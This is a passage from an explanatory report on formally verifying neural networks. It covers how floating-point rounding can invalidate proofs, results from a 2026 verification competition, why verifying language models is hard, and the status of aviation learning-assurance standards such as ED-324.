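Many verification tools treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. The exact answer is 1, but a computer working from left to right in standard double precision rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Different processors or compilers may add a unit's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs.

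In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding error can make verification results wrong in practice. They searched systematically and found inputs that broke contracts a tool had supposedly proved. They also built networks that led another tool to wrong results. Katz and colleagues acknowledge the problem in Reluplex, which monitors its accumulated rounding error but does not guarantee correct answers.

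The problem also affected the competition, where earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a contract's limits by a small tolerance. Two tools could therefore both count as correct when one proved a contract and the other refuted it. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to be exactly within the region and ran the network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that missed the unsafe set by up to 0.0001 still scored, but no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that even this reference calculation has limited precision.

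The simplest protection is a margin. In the two-unit example, y can reach exactly 1, so rounding error on real hardware could push it slightly past a contract limit of 1. A limit of 1.5 leaves plenty of room. The auditor should compare the margin with a bound on the rounding error for the processor and software in service. If engineers later compress the weights to save memory, they have made a different network and need to repeat the proof.

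### The distance to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 contracts for this network. But each contract covers only one photograph with changes to some or all of its pixels, which is far narrower than a contract that applies "whenever the intruder is directly ahead".

Two vision transformers are closer to language models in design because they use the same attention mechanism. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet the winning tool settled just 123 of their 200 contracts. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The test set isn't enough to tell whether ACT was right, because the test set's designers had removed most contracts with known counterexamples.

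*BEAVER* (2025) tested open language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The largest has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and more than 900,000 times as many as either vision transformer.

Some researchers verify parts of a language model instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for small changes to particular inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) works with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, but explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all possible inputs.

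### Writing "safe output" as a formula

A proof needs a precisely defined input region and set of unsafe outputs, so faster tools alone would not be enough. For ACAS Xu, "never advises clear of conflict" means that at least one other advisory always has a lower score, which can be written as a few inequalities. No comparable formula exists for "gives no dangerous advice" in ordinary language.

The number of possible inputs is also a difficulty. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proving a property for every prompt is practical only if a compact rule, such as a fixed command followed by a number, describes the permitted prompts.

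The competition's safeNLP problems, which illustrate the difficulty, concern small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The contract covers a box that encloses the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. Tools found violations in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of these may be harmless, because a box can contain points that match no real sentence. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, which the contract doesn't cover.

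Limits on tool calls are easier to write as formulas than limits on prose. An example is "the chlorine dose is between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre", though no simple formula exists for a tool that runs scripts. A permission gateway can check the chlorine formula on every call, which takes much less work than proving that the model will never violate it. Proof is more valuable where refusing a command would itself be dangerous, as it might be during a landing.

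BEAVER offers a weaker guarantee. It checks every output sequence whose probability is above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a million, it could skip 100,000 harmful sequences that each have a probability of one in ten million, and together these would occur 1% of the time. A language model's probabilities also change with the prompt, so a result for one prompt doesn't apply to others.

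### Aviation's learning-assurance standard

Aviation regulators use the term learning assurance for evidence that developers trained and tested a learned component properly. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on a standard for learning assurance, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what such a standard would need to cover.

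EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025 on a draft process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2026. Because October 2026 falls between those dates, an auditor should confirm that the final text is out before citing it. A supplier that followed the draft may have to repeat some work.

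The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, a nonbinding guidance document, in March 2024. Ladner and colleagues list a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for learning assurance.

Collins Aerospace also supplied the competition with three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the networks' contracts require the estimate to stay within a range, and others require it to move in the right direction as a sensor reading changes. Seven tools produced a result for all 62 contracts, and all seven found that the networks violate the same 17. For each violation, as with ACAS Xu's property 2, an engineer has to decide whether to change the network or the contract.
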